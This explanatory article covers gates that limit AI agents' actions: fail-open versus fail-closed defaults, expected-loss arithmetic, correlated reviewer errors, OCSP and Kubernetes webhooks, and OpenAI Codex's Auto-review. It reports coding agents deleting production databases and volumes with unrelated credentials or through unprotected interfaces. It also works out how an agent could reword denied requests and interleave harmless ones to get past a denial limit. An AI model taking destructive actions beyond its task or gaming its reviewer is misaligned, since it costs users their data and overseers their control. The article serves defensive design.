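# Limiting an AI agent's actions by the strength of the checks behind them, and blocking when a check fails

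## What a gate decides, and what it does without an answer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model acts by writing a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The software executes the call and returns the result to the model. Many systems put a gate between the request and its execution, where the system allows the proposed action, blocks it, or holds it until a named piece of evidence arrives or a deadline passes. The reviewer is the person, second model, test or fixed rule that decides whether to allow or block each proposed action, and that decision is the verdict.

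Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that can no longer connect to its database. The agent reads a configuration file and edits it. When the program still fails, the agent requests a command that would delete the live production database, which holds the customers' records, so that it can build a clean copy. The three tool calls have much the same form, but a mistaken read usually does almost no harm, a mistaken edit takes a few minutes to undo with the version history, and a mistaken deletion could ruin the company. Reading, reversible writing and irreversible change are therefore different action classes, or groups of actions with similar consequences.

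Whoever builds the gate has to decide how strong the evidence must be for each class of action. A check provides stronger evidence the more it lowers the probability that an approved action is wrong or harmful. A quick check by a small model might be enough for the edit but not for the deletion. The cap, meaning the most consequential class that the available evidence permits, would then be reversible writing.

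The builder also has to decide what the gate does when it receives no usable verdict. The reviewing model can time out, its provider can return an error, or the reply can be empty or garbled. A gate that fails closed treats a missing verdict as no permission and blocks the action, while one that fails open lets the action run. This decision belongs with the rules about action classes, though it is easy to make it separately in error-handling code, because a missing verdict means that the reviewer has supplied no evidence.

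### Permission and evidence

Authorization means someone entitled to allow an action has allowed it. Verification means there is some reason to think the action is correct. A system can have either without the other.

ACS, the Australian professional body for computing, reported a 2026 incident at PocketOS, an American company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. According to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, the coding agent Cursor was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for trials) when it hit a credential mismatch. It found an access token unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the latest backups, which were stored on the same volume. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, said the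 request carried valid credentials, so Railway's interface accepted it as it would have accepted one from a deployment script. Railway later recovered the data.

The token showed that its holder had permission to delete volumes, but no step checked whether this volume should be deleted. Crane also published a statement in which the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the system lacked a confirmation step whether or not that explanation is accurate.

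Permission was less in doubt in a case Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. Alexey Grigorev had let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run Terraform, a tool that builds and destroys whole server setups from a written description. He forgot to supply the file describing the existing setup, so the agent created duplicates. When he supplied the file to help with the clean-up, the agent issued a "destroy" operation that matched the file and wiped two websites, including 2.5 years of records. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs destructive commands himself, adding human review to a process that had relied on little more than authorization.

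Verification also covers more than one question. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) separates whether an action would follow the rules (stay under budget, touch only permitted files, call only authorized tools) from whether it would do what the user wanted. Software can predict rule-following and confirm it afterwards. The paper argues that what the user wanted can only be estimated, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind. It therefore recommends a pass or fail on the rules and a separate, openly uncertain score for intent. The claim that intent can only be estimated seems a little strong, since a developer who looks at the outcome can usually tell whether it is what they meant. But a gate has to decide before the action, when the best it can have is a probability, and finding out afterwards is too late if it has allowed the agent to delete a database.

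*The Verification Gap in Networked Physical AI* (2026) separates three responsibilities: judging whether the evidence is sufficient, having the authority to decide based on it, and checking present conditions just before the action. An agent can contribute a record without gaining permission to act on it. In the database example, a trial restore of the backup is evidence, the developer's approval is authority, and a last look at whether customers are placing orders is the check of present conditions. The framework's evaluation stops before this last check, so it doesn't measure how well the check would work.

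### Why the default is refusal, and when it should not be

The idea of refusing when there is no answer is much older than AI agents. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a tutorial on protecting information in shared computers that included eight design principles. Under one of them, "fail-safe defaults", a system denies access by default and grants it only under specified conditions. They credited this principle to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965.

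They argued that the designers of a large system will think too little about some of its objects, and that an object nobody thought about is safer locked. They also argued that a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people notice quickly, whereas one that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The same argument applies, with little change, to missing verdicts. If a gate runs everything except what the reviewer blocks, the agent keeps working after the reviewer crashes, and it may be weeks before anyone finds out. If the gate needs an explicit "allow", work stops and somebody investigates.

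Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. A gate's default has no effect on an action that bypasses the gate. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had protections, but that the agent bypassed them by calling an old interface that lacked them.

Whether a "fail-safe" door should lock or unlock when the power fails depends on the hazard. A fire door on an escape route should unlock so that people aren't trapped inside, while a bank vault should stay locked to prevent theft. Engineers often call the vault's behaviour "fail-secure". Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a review of Saltzer and Schroeder's list, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency.

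The emergency exit seems the best of the three models for an agent's gate, because its default depends on who is passing through and in which direction. A gate could likewise allow reads and block deletions while its reviewer is down. Some actions are like leaving through that exit. If an agent has begun a faulty change to a live system and proposes to stop it, blocking that action may do more damage than allowing it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

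### Weighing the loss against the delay

A simple rule covers both the vault and the fire door. Allow an action if

p × L ≤ H

where p is the probability that the action is bad, given the evidence; L is the loss if a bad action runs; and H is the cost of holding the action, including delay, a reviewer's time and any harm that comes from not acting. For the fire door H is enormous. For the vault H is small and L is large. If L is 500 times H, the rule tolerates at most one bad action in 500.

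The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 are bad (harmful or wrong) and 99,000 are good. The reviewer catches 90% of the bad actions and blocks 1% of the good ones. This results in 100 misses, which are bad actions the reviewer allows, and 990 false blocks, which are good actions the gate stops. The reviewer approves 98,110 actions in all, of which 100, or about 1 in 980, are bad.

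Suppose the verdict is missing for a reason unrelated to the action, such as an outage at the provider. The outage adds no information about the action, so the risk that it is bad stays at 1 in 100. By contrast, 900 of the 1,890 actions the reviewer blocks are bad, which is nearly half. A gate that fails closed treats both groups the same way. That can be the right policy, but it has to be justified by the size of the loss a bad action could cause, because an outage is no reason to suspect the action.

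If a second reviewer is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, it passes 10 of the 100 remaining bad actions and about 97,030 of the good ones. The risk falls to about 1 in 9,700. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes the same 100 bad actions and the risk doesn't change.

| Evidence at the gate | Chance that the action is bad | Expected loss if L = 500 H | Expected loss if L = 5,000 H |
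|---|---|---|---|
| None (missing verdict) | 1 in 100 | 5 H: hold | 50 H: hold |
| One approval | 1 in 980 | 0.51 H: allow | 5.1 H: hold |
| Two approvals, independent errors | 1 in 9,700 | 0.05 H: allow | 0.52 H: allow |
| Two approvals, identical errors | 1 in 980 | 0.51 H: allow | 5.1 H: hold |

If H is the loss from holding an action, the gate can allow potential losses of up to 100H with no verdict, about 980H with one approval, and about 9,700H with two approvals from reviewers whose errors are independent. At 500H, the gate holds the action if the verdict is missing and allows it after one approval, so a second reviewer makes no difference. At 5,000H, the second approval is needed. If a bad edit loses 20H and a bad deletion loses 500H, edits can go ahead while the reviewer is down, but deletions can't. On this arithmetic, a gate that handles both should neither always fail open nor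 always fail closed.

The rule sets the minimum evidence needed to allow an action, but more evidence may still be worth getting. In the example, adding the independent reviewer stops 90 more bad actions and causes about 980 more false blocks. If each bad action counts as a loss of 500 H, the reviewer prevents a loss of 45,000 H and adds about 980 H in false blocks, not counting the resources needed to run the second review on every approved action.

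The result also depends on the starting value of p. An approval from this reviewer divides the odds that an action is bad by about ten (0.10 ÷ 0.99), whatever those odds were. The 1% figure is an average over everything the agent proposes, and a proposal to delete a production database during a small repair is more likely to be bad than the average one. If half of such proposals are bad, about 1 in 11 of those approved are still bad, and if each bad one causes a loss of 500 H, the expected loss per approval is 46 H. A reviewer with good overall figures can therefore be far too weak for the actions that matter most.

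Missing verdicts need the same care, because the check may have failed for a reason related to the action. Long, tangled commands may time out more often, and an attacker may be able to make the check fail on purpose. If the reviewer times out on 1% of good actions and 5% of bad ones, about 1 in 21 of the actions without a verdict is bad. An edit at 50 times H should then wait, even though the gate could have allowed it during an ordinary outage.

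Builders can also reduce L. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) changed its interface so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from its dashboard already did. If such a window cuts L from 5,000 times H to 50 times H (invented figures again), it affects the decision more than a second reviewer could. The window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes.

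### How independent a second reviewer is

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege also applies here. A lock should need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The protection comes from the holders being separate, and it is hard to know how separate two language models are.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often model judges err on the same items. The judges picked the better of two answers, where the right choice was already known. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs. The correlation between their errors, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap, averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent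 judges would have. The paper calculates an effective number of independent judges as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these three models, it is about 1.4. Ten judges made from five smaller open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of about 3.5. The effective number summarizes lost information but does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

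If the two reviewers in the invented gate also have a correlation of ρ = 0.56, and each misses a bad action with probability m, both miss it with probability m² + ρm(1 − m). With m at 0.10, this is 0.060 instead of the 0.010 expected under independence, so 60 bad actions in 1,000 get past both, and about 1 approved action in 1,600 is bad. At a loss of 5,000 times H per bad action, the expected loss from approving is 3.1 H, so holding is the better choice again. A builder who assumed independence would have estimated the risk at about a sixth of this. The 0.56 comes from judging answers, and the correlation could be higher or lower for reviewing tool calls.

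Choosing models from different companies does not reliably keep them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or a base architecture, but also between models that are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as capability rises. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors overlapped about as much in pairs from different companies as in pairs from the same company. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, a different kind of automated judge, though it tested only two decision models.

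In Hossain and colleagues' tests, pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one did lower the overlap, bringing the correlation down to 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and on the same 400 pairs a majority vote of the three leading models was right more often (93.3%) than one of a mixed bank of eleven (91.5%). For a database deletion, a trial restore of the backup seems more likely than a second model to fail in different cases from the first, because the result does not depend on how convincing the agent's reasons are. Shared information also matters, since in Grigorev's case a second model that saw only the same Terraform file might well have approved the same command.

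These doubts about p are the best argument against relying on the expected-loss rule alone. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a set of mandatory gates that each return pass, fail or unknown. It permits an action only if every applicable gate returns a pass. Risk scores can still help with monitoring and with routing cases to reviewers, but a good score cannot make up for a failed or unknown gate. The design also does not let any learned component authorize a consequential action. That amounts to a ceiling, a fixed limit on an agent's authority that no amount of evidence can raise.

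A ceiling blocks some good actions that the arithmetic would have allowed. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for irreversible changes, because a modest error in p does the most damage there and nobody can try again. With a ceiling, the system must also escalate more decisions to a reviewer with more authority or better evidence. That reviewer is usually a person, and people who receive too many requests start approving them unread.

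## Browser certificate checks and Kubernetes admission webhooks

Long before AI agents existed, web browsers needed a default for when a check returned no verdict. When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to that site's name. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to do this, issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site. Anyone who steals the matching private key can pose as the site until the certificate expires, which in the early 2010s could take years. The owner can ask the authority to revoke the certificate sooner, but browsers will keep accepting it unless they learn that it was revoked.

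For years, browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether a certificate had been revoked. The browser asks the certificate authority about one certificate and gets back a signed answer that stays valid for a few days. Here the browser is the gate, the authority is the reviewer, and an unanswered query is a missing verdict. If the browser accepts the certificate without an answer, it fails open, which browser engineers call "soft-fail". If it refuses the connection, it fails closed, which they call "hard-fail".

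Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, tested what browsers did when they couldn't check whether a certificate had been revoked. For *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, he wrote a small program that sat between the browser and the network. It let connections to secure sites through and returned an error to everything else, including every revocation check. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari loaded the page with no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 only dropped its usual mark for a higher grade of certificate. Chrome 12 on Windows showed a warning that Langley suspected many people would ignore. It refused to connect only to sites that had opted into stricter security, and Langley later changed that behaviour.

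### How an attacker defeats the check

An attack on a browser that fails open goes like this:

1. The attacker steals a site's private key, and the owner discovers the theft and revokes the certificate.
2. The attacker sets up a fake Wi-Fi access point, and a victim connects to it.
3. The victim's browser tries to open the site, and the attacker replies in the site's place with the revoked certificate.
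4. The browser sends an OCSP query, which travels through the same access point. The attacker discards it.
5. The browser gets no answer and accepts the certificate.

Because the authority signs its answers, the attacker can't forge a favourable one, but doesn't need to. A stolen key is only useful to someone who can intercept the victim's traffic to the site, and an attacker close enough to the victim to do that can usually intercept the query too. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. He wrote that even if it works 99% of the time, it is worthless "because it only works when you don't need it".

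An attacker close to the website's servers is a harder case, because the victim's revocation query takes a different route that the attacker can't block. Langley thought in 2011 that revocation would work in this case, but ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) gives two reasons why he changed his mind. The attacker can save a favourable answer from before the revocation and attach it to the certificate until that answer expires. An attacker who controls the site can also obtain new certificates, because authorities test control by looking for a page on the site or sending an email.

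The same post describes a case in which failing open is still useful. Some systems check whether a signed program's certificate has been revoked before they run the program. Someone who can email a malicious program to a victim usually can't also block the victim's OCSP queries, so the check stops some attacks even if the system runs the program when no answer comes. The value of failing open therefore depends on whether the attacker can cause the failure. In the case of an AI agent, someone who plants instructions in a web page probably can't take the reviewing model offline, but might be able to get the agent to issue a command so long that the reviewer times out.

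### Why browsers would not block

Langley had several objections to the obvious remedy of refusing the connection when no answer came. Hotel Wi-Fi often has a secure login page and blocks all other traffic, including OCSP queries, until the guest logs in, so a strict browser would refuse to show the login page. An outage at an authority would also take down every site that relied on it. Langley imagined Verisign, then a large authority, spending six hours rebuilding a corrupted database while large parts of the secure web stopped working. Attackers would have a reason to cause such outages, since knocking out one OCSP service would disable many websites.

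Google Trust Services (2026), Google's certificate authority, recorded an 82-minute disruption to its OCSP servers on 15 April 2026. The disruption would have made little difference to browsers that fail open or no longer send OCSP queries.

Some invented figures show how bad the choice was. Suppose that 100 in every 100 million connections are attacks with a revoked certificate, that attackers make the query fail every time, and that queries fail by accident on 1% of honest connections. About a million queries then go unanswered, and about 1 in 10,000 of those involves an attack. A browser that fails open stops none of the attacks, while one that fails closed stops all 100 but also breaks about a million honest connections. Under the expected-loss rule, failing closed is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 10,000 times as much harm as a page that won't load.

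The query also slowed browsing and reduced privacy under either default. In 2012, Langley put the median time for a successful check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second. When something blocks the query, a page can stall for up to 15 seconds, according to a wiki page by Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Each query also reveals to the authority which site a user is about to visit.

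### Removing the live query

Browser makers and certificate authorities eventually got out of this choice by making the live query unnecessary, in two ways.

One approach was to send browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance. In 2012 Langley announced that Chrome would receive one through its update mechanism. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, whereas a live query only has to be blocked for a few seconds during the attack.

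Chrome's list of revoked certificates was never complete. Langley had hoped certificate authorities would label the revocations that mattered for security, so that Chrome could leave out the administrative ones, but most didn't. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), he estimated the 4.2 million revocations he found in a quick search would take up 39 MB, and a list built to last five years would need about 300 MB. He doubted this was a good use of users' bandwidth and storage.

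Better compression has since made it practical for browsers to download a much more complete list of revoked certificates. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a list of all revoked certificates that appear in public logs. Firefox updates it every 12 hours, downloading an average of 300 kB a day. Chrome's list was about 600 kB and covered around 1% of revocations. Mozilla includes everything because about half of revocations come with no stated reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. As Firefox moved 80% of its checks to the new list, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

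The other way was to make certificates expire sooner, as Langley had argued in 2011. If a certificate lasts only a few days, the authority can "revoke" it by not renewing it, and a six-hour outage does no harm because sites have days in which to renew. A long-lived certificate keeps working if no message arrives from the authority, but a short-lived one soon expires unless the authority renews it, so an attacker can't extend it by blocking messages.

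The industry's rules now allow both methods. *Ballot SC063v4* (2023), a rule change by the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common standards, made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. It also removed the duty to revoke short-lived certificates, defined since 15 March 2026 as those valid for no more than seven days. Of the 29 authorities that voted, 28 were in favour, as were Google, Mozilla and Apple.

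Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason and the burden of running the service as another. The service handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak that year. Let's Encrypt did not give the weakness that Langley attacked as its reason for ending OCSP, but that weakness does appear in the case for short-lived certificates. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and announces that any site can request certificates valid for 160 hours.

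The change is not complete. In its customer notice *October 2025* (2025), Google Trust Services postponed the end of its OCSP support to 1 May 2026 because some users still depended on it. According to *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, last updated in July 2026, the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still last 90 days, and Let's Encrypt will cut the maximum to 45 days by February 2028. Even with a six-day certificate, a thief can use a stolen key for up to six days, much longer than Firefox's 12-hour update cycle.

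### A checker that can stop the whole cluster

Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across a cluster of servers, has the opposite default. Every change to the cluster goes as a request to a central component called the API server. Before carrying out the change, the server can send the request to an outside checker, called an admission webhook. A company might use one to reject any program that asks for administrator rights. The webhook has to return the request's identifier and a field named "allowed", set to true or false, according to *Dynamic Admission Control*, the Kubernetes reference documentation for version 1.35.

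The API server waits ten seconds by default for a webhook to respond. If the call fails, the failurePolicy setting determines whether the server rejects the request (Fail) or lets it continue (Ignore). Kubernetes' current guidance, *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, gives Fail as the default. Cai's slides, *Admission Webhooks Configuration and Debugging Best Practices*, distinguish a real rejection from a failed call, which can be caused by an internal error in the webhook, a timeout, a broken connection or a malformed reply. Under Fail, any of these failures stops the change.

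When a webhook's failure policy is Fail, nobody can make a change that the webhook covers while it is down. Suppose the API server is available 99.95% of the time and a webhook that checks every change is available 99.5% of the time (invented figures). If their outages are unrelated, the time when nobody can change the cluster rises from about 4 hours a year to about 48. With three such webhooks, it rises to about 135 hours.

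Two copies of the webhook would both be down for only about 13 minutes a year if their outages were unrelated, but copies can fail together, much as two reviewing models can make the same mistake. *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)*, a conference talk, describes a cluster that used Kyverno, a tool for enforcing security policies, with its webhooks set to Fail. The operators had made sure that the two copies ran on different machines, but both machines happened to be in the same failure domain, a part of the data centre that can go down as a unit, and a fault hit that domain.

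### A webhook that blocks its own restart

A webhook set to Fail can also prevent its own repair. Programs in Kubernetes run in units called pods, and when a machine fails, Kubernetes creates replacement pods elsewhere. The webhook's own program often runs in a pod in the cluster it guards. If it checks every new pod, one crash can be enough:

1. The machine running the webhook's only pod fails.
2. Kubernetes requests a replacement pod on another machine.
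3. The API server sends that request to the webhook for approval.
4. The webhook is down, so the call fails, and the API server rejects the replacement.

Every retry fails the same way, and the API server rejects all other new pods in the meantime. The Kubernetes guidance describes several variants. Two webhooks that check each other's pods can't restart if both go down at once. A webhook can block the networking software it relies on to receive requests. Even a running webhook can reject its own replacement if the new pod lacks a label that the webhook's policy requires.

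In *How to Not Destroy Your Kubernetes Clusters* (2022), Qian Ding, an engineer who helped run more than 100 clusters, describes an outage in which missing webhook services stopped new pods. A test engineer accidentally created and then deleted a load balancer whose name was too long, and a faulty program responded by deleting every service in a cluster of 2,000 machines. Services are the network addresses through which programs in a cluster reach each other, and some of them belonged to webhooks. At 18:10, an alert showed that the cluster was failing to create pods. The team identified the missing service at 19:16 and had restored all the critical webhook services by 19:20, 70 minutes after the alert. The slides don't give the webhooks' failurePolicy, but Fail would block pod creation in this way.

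An unresponsive webhook can disrupt much more than the changes it was meant to check. Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes an upgrade of a development cluster at a client of the consultancy Jetstack. One of the cluster's control servers had to update a configuration record before it could start, and the update timed out waiting for a webhook that didn't respond. The upgrade halted and the API server became unreliable, so healthy machines could no longer report their status. Google's automatic repair system treated them as broken and kept destroying and recreating them, which cut off every team using the cluster. Egan doesn't name the webhook's failurePolicy, and Ignore might not have prevented the outage, because the API server still waits for the timeout before it lets a request through.

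The team recovered by deleting the webhook's configuration, a change that didn't need the webhook's approval. But SysEleven, a company that hosts Kubernetes clusters, has seen failing webhooks congest the API server until the attempted fix also timed out.

The documented remedies mostly narrow what the webhook checks. Operators should exclude the namespace (a named section of the cluster) where the webhook runs and the one that holds Kubernetes' own components. They should also set a short timeout and run several copies of the webhook. After the outage, Egan's team limited its webhook to the namespaces and the two object types that its policy covered, and added a probe that restarts the webhook when it stops responding.

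Each exemption is also a way around the gate. Anyone who can create pods in the excluded namespace can avoid the check, so the guidance is to restrict access to that namespace. Exemptions by label are riskier because ordinary users may be able to add the label. An agent's gate needs a similar exemption if the agent might have to repair the reviewer, and it seems safer to give that exemption to a person with separate credentials than to the agent.

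The guidance recommends Ignore rather than Fail for webhooks that edit requests, for example by adding a missing security setting. It also recommends a separate check afterwards that the final request complies with the policy. If the editing webhook is down, requests that already comply still go through, and the later check blocks the rest.

Where possible, the project recommends replacing webhooks with rules written in a small expression language built into Kubernetes. The API server evaluates these rules itself, so there is no outside service to go down. Like Firefox with its stored list, the API server already has the information needed for the decision. An agent's gate can also evaluate a fixed rule locally, such as a ban on deleting production volumes. A check that needs a language model's judgement usually depends on a call to an outside provider, and that call can fail.

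## OpenAI Codex's Auto-review

Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, depends on such a call. Codex must ask permission for certain actions, and Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI released it in April 2026, after adding an early version called Guardian to Codex's code in March.

### The path of one action

Codex works inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the agent's commands. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can read files, edit those in its working folder and run commands there, but it can't use the network. An agent repairing a program's database connection, as in the first example, would go through these steps:

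1. The agent reads the configuration file and edits it. The sandbox permits both, so they run without review.
2. The agent wants to delete the production database, which is on a cloud provider's servers. The sandbox blocks network access, so the agent requests an exception.
3. Codex sends the request to the reviewer agent.
4. The reviewer allows or blocks the command and gives its reasons.
5. If the reviewer allows the command, it runs. If not, Codex passes the reasons to the agent, which has to find a safer way or ask the user.

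The reviewer also checks edits outside the working folder, browser visits to new websites, and calls to outside tools that declare side effects.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Auto-review. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

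Skipping review for the 9,280 is reasonable only if actions inside the sandbox can't do much lasting damage. OpenAI's defaults help limit such damage. Codex recommends write access for folders under version control and read-only access for other folders. It also keeps the version history read-only, so a developer can restore saved versions of files the agent ruins, but may lose work not yet saved to the history.

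The reviewer does not check actions that the sandbox or a user's own rules already allow. If a developer turns on unrestricted network access, the database deletion needs no exception, so it goes unreviewed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had a rule allowing every command beginning with "python". A Python script can do almost anything, so such a rule lets the agent avoid most review. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, recommends narrow rules, such as allowing only a project's test command.

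The same page describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on doesn't enable network access, add folders the agent can write to or remove protection from any files. One setting determines which actions need approval and another determines who approves them, and Auto-review changes only the second. The description is accurate about the boundary but understates what the user gives up, because a model can now approve an action that the user would have refused, and the user may not hear about it until after it has run.

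### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer gets a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action the agent proposes. For a network request, a sample in OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* (2026) lists the address, protocol and port. The reviewer can also run read-only checks to fill gaps, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

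The reviewer doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. An early code change, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, also made Codex send the reviewer the reason for a sandbox block, but not the agent's justification for retrying, when the agent retries the blocked command. Withholding the agent's reasoning and justification probably makes the reviewer harder to persuade, but it also removes evidence, because the agent's reasoning might reveal a bad plan behind a harmless-looking request.

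Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent is optimized to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. The two can still make the same mistakes, though. In April the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. The March version also used GPT-5.4 where the provider offered it, and otherwise used the same model as the main agent.

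### From a risk score to a rule about authorization

In the first version, the reviewer gave each action a single risk score, and Codex approved the action only if the score was below 80, according to *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, a code change of 7 March 2026 copied in a mirror of OpenAI's repository.

OpenAI replaced the numeric score within weeks. A change of 13 March, *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI (#13860)*, recorded a risk level alongside the score, and the score was gone by 10 April. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two ratings, one for risk, from low to critical, and one for how clearly the user authorized the action, from unknown to high.

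Under the current rule, low-risk and medium-risk actions can run if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough user authorization and must not match any rule that forbids them. Critical-risk actions don't run at all.

The separate ratings also fix a confusion in the earlier design. In *prompt changes to guardian (#14263)*, OpenAI told the reviewer to mark an action as low or medium risk if the user had explicitly asked for it, even though deleting a database is just as destructive when someone has asked for it. With two ratings, the reviewer can record that an action was both dangerous and wanted.

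Auto-review therefore requires more evidence for more consequential actions, but only evidence that the action is permitted, not that it is correct. This would matter in a case like Alexey Grigorev's, where a reviewer could have read his request for a clean-up as authorization for the "destroy" command. Evidence of which servers the command would destroy was missing, and the rule as OpenAI summarizes it doesn't require anyone to check that.

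### Denials, timeouts and other failures

Auto-review has failed closed from the start. The March version blocked the action if the review timed out, failed to start, returned malformed output or hit any other error. In the current version, the action still doesn't run if the review times out or if Codex can't build the reviewer's prompt, complete the review session or parse the reply. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* similarly advises outside developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to "fail closed when review is unavailable".

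What has changed is how Codex reports a timeout. Before a fix in April 2026, according to Vaughan (2026), in *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong*, a timeout looked the same as a denial on the user's screen, so people debugged their policies when the real problem was a slow network. The Codex app now has a separate "Timed out" status, and the agent gets a different message in each case:

- After a denial, Codex passes on the reviewer's reasons and tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise it must stop and ask the user.
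- After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

If 1% of the 720 reviews in the snapshot had failed, Codex would have blocked about 7 actions for technical reasons, as many as the reviewer denied. If both kinds of block produced the same message, the agent would be misinformed about why roughly half of its blocked actions were stopped. The reviewer approves about 99% of requests, so if the failures were unrelated to the content of the actions, nearly all of those 7 would have been approved. An agent that mistook the failures for denials would abandon good actions or look for unnecessary workarounds. Mistaking a denial for a technical failure is more dangerous, because the agent would try the denied action again.

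OpenAI's documentation makes this distinction only for timeouts, but a bug from March shows why other failures need it too. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) traces the bug to an error in Microsoft's Azure service, through which some customers run OpenAI's models. Stray pieces of the model's reasoning in the reply caused the review to finish without an assessment. OpenAI fixed the cause, and the issue was closed on 23 March. Codex had correctly blocked the action, but according to Vaughan's April article on failure modes, it also gave the action a high risk rating by default. No reviewer had assessed the risk, so anyone reading the log later could have mistaken a software fault for evidence that the agent had tried something dangerous.

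Failing closed disrupts less work here than it did in the Kubernetes clusters, where one failed webhook could stop every new pod. If the reviewer went down completely, Codex would block the 720 requests, about 1 action in 14, and the other 9,280 could continue. The agent could still read, edit and test while it waited. The sandbox therefore reduces the disruption from holding an action as well as the harm from a bad one.

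### Repeated denials and the user's override

Codex also interrupts an agent's current turn, meaning the work that follows one message from the user, after 3 consecutive denials or 10 denials in the last 50 reviews. Trębacz and colleagues cite attempts to game the reviewer as the reason for this limit.

Three denials in a row are much more likely to have a systematic cause, such as an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, a badly written policy or a broken reviewer, than to be random mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly denied 1% of good requests at random, the chance of it denying three in a row would be one in a million. Timeouts shouldn't count toward the three, since Codex doesn't treat them as denials. If Codex does count malformed replies as denials, three in a row would end the turn even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

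The limit is a weak defence against an agent that keeps rewording a bad request, especially if the agent spaces out its attempts. Suppose each version has a 9.7% chance of getting through, the miss rate OpenAI measured on overeager actions, and the reviewer judges each version independently. An agent that made three attempts in a row would then have a 26% chance of success. But any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count, so an agent that mixed in harmless requests could make ten attempts and have a 64% chance. If it put five approved requests between attempts, it would never reach 10 denials in 50 reviews and could continue indefinitely. The real chances are probably lower, because a reviewer that denied one version of a request will tend to deny the next.

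A user who disagrees with a denial can use the "/approve" command to open a list of recent denials and approve one action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

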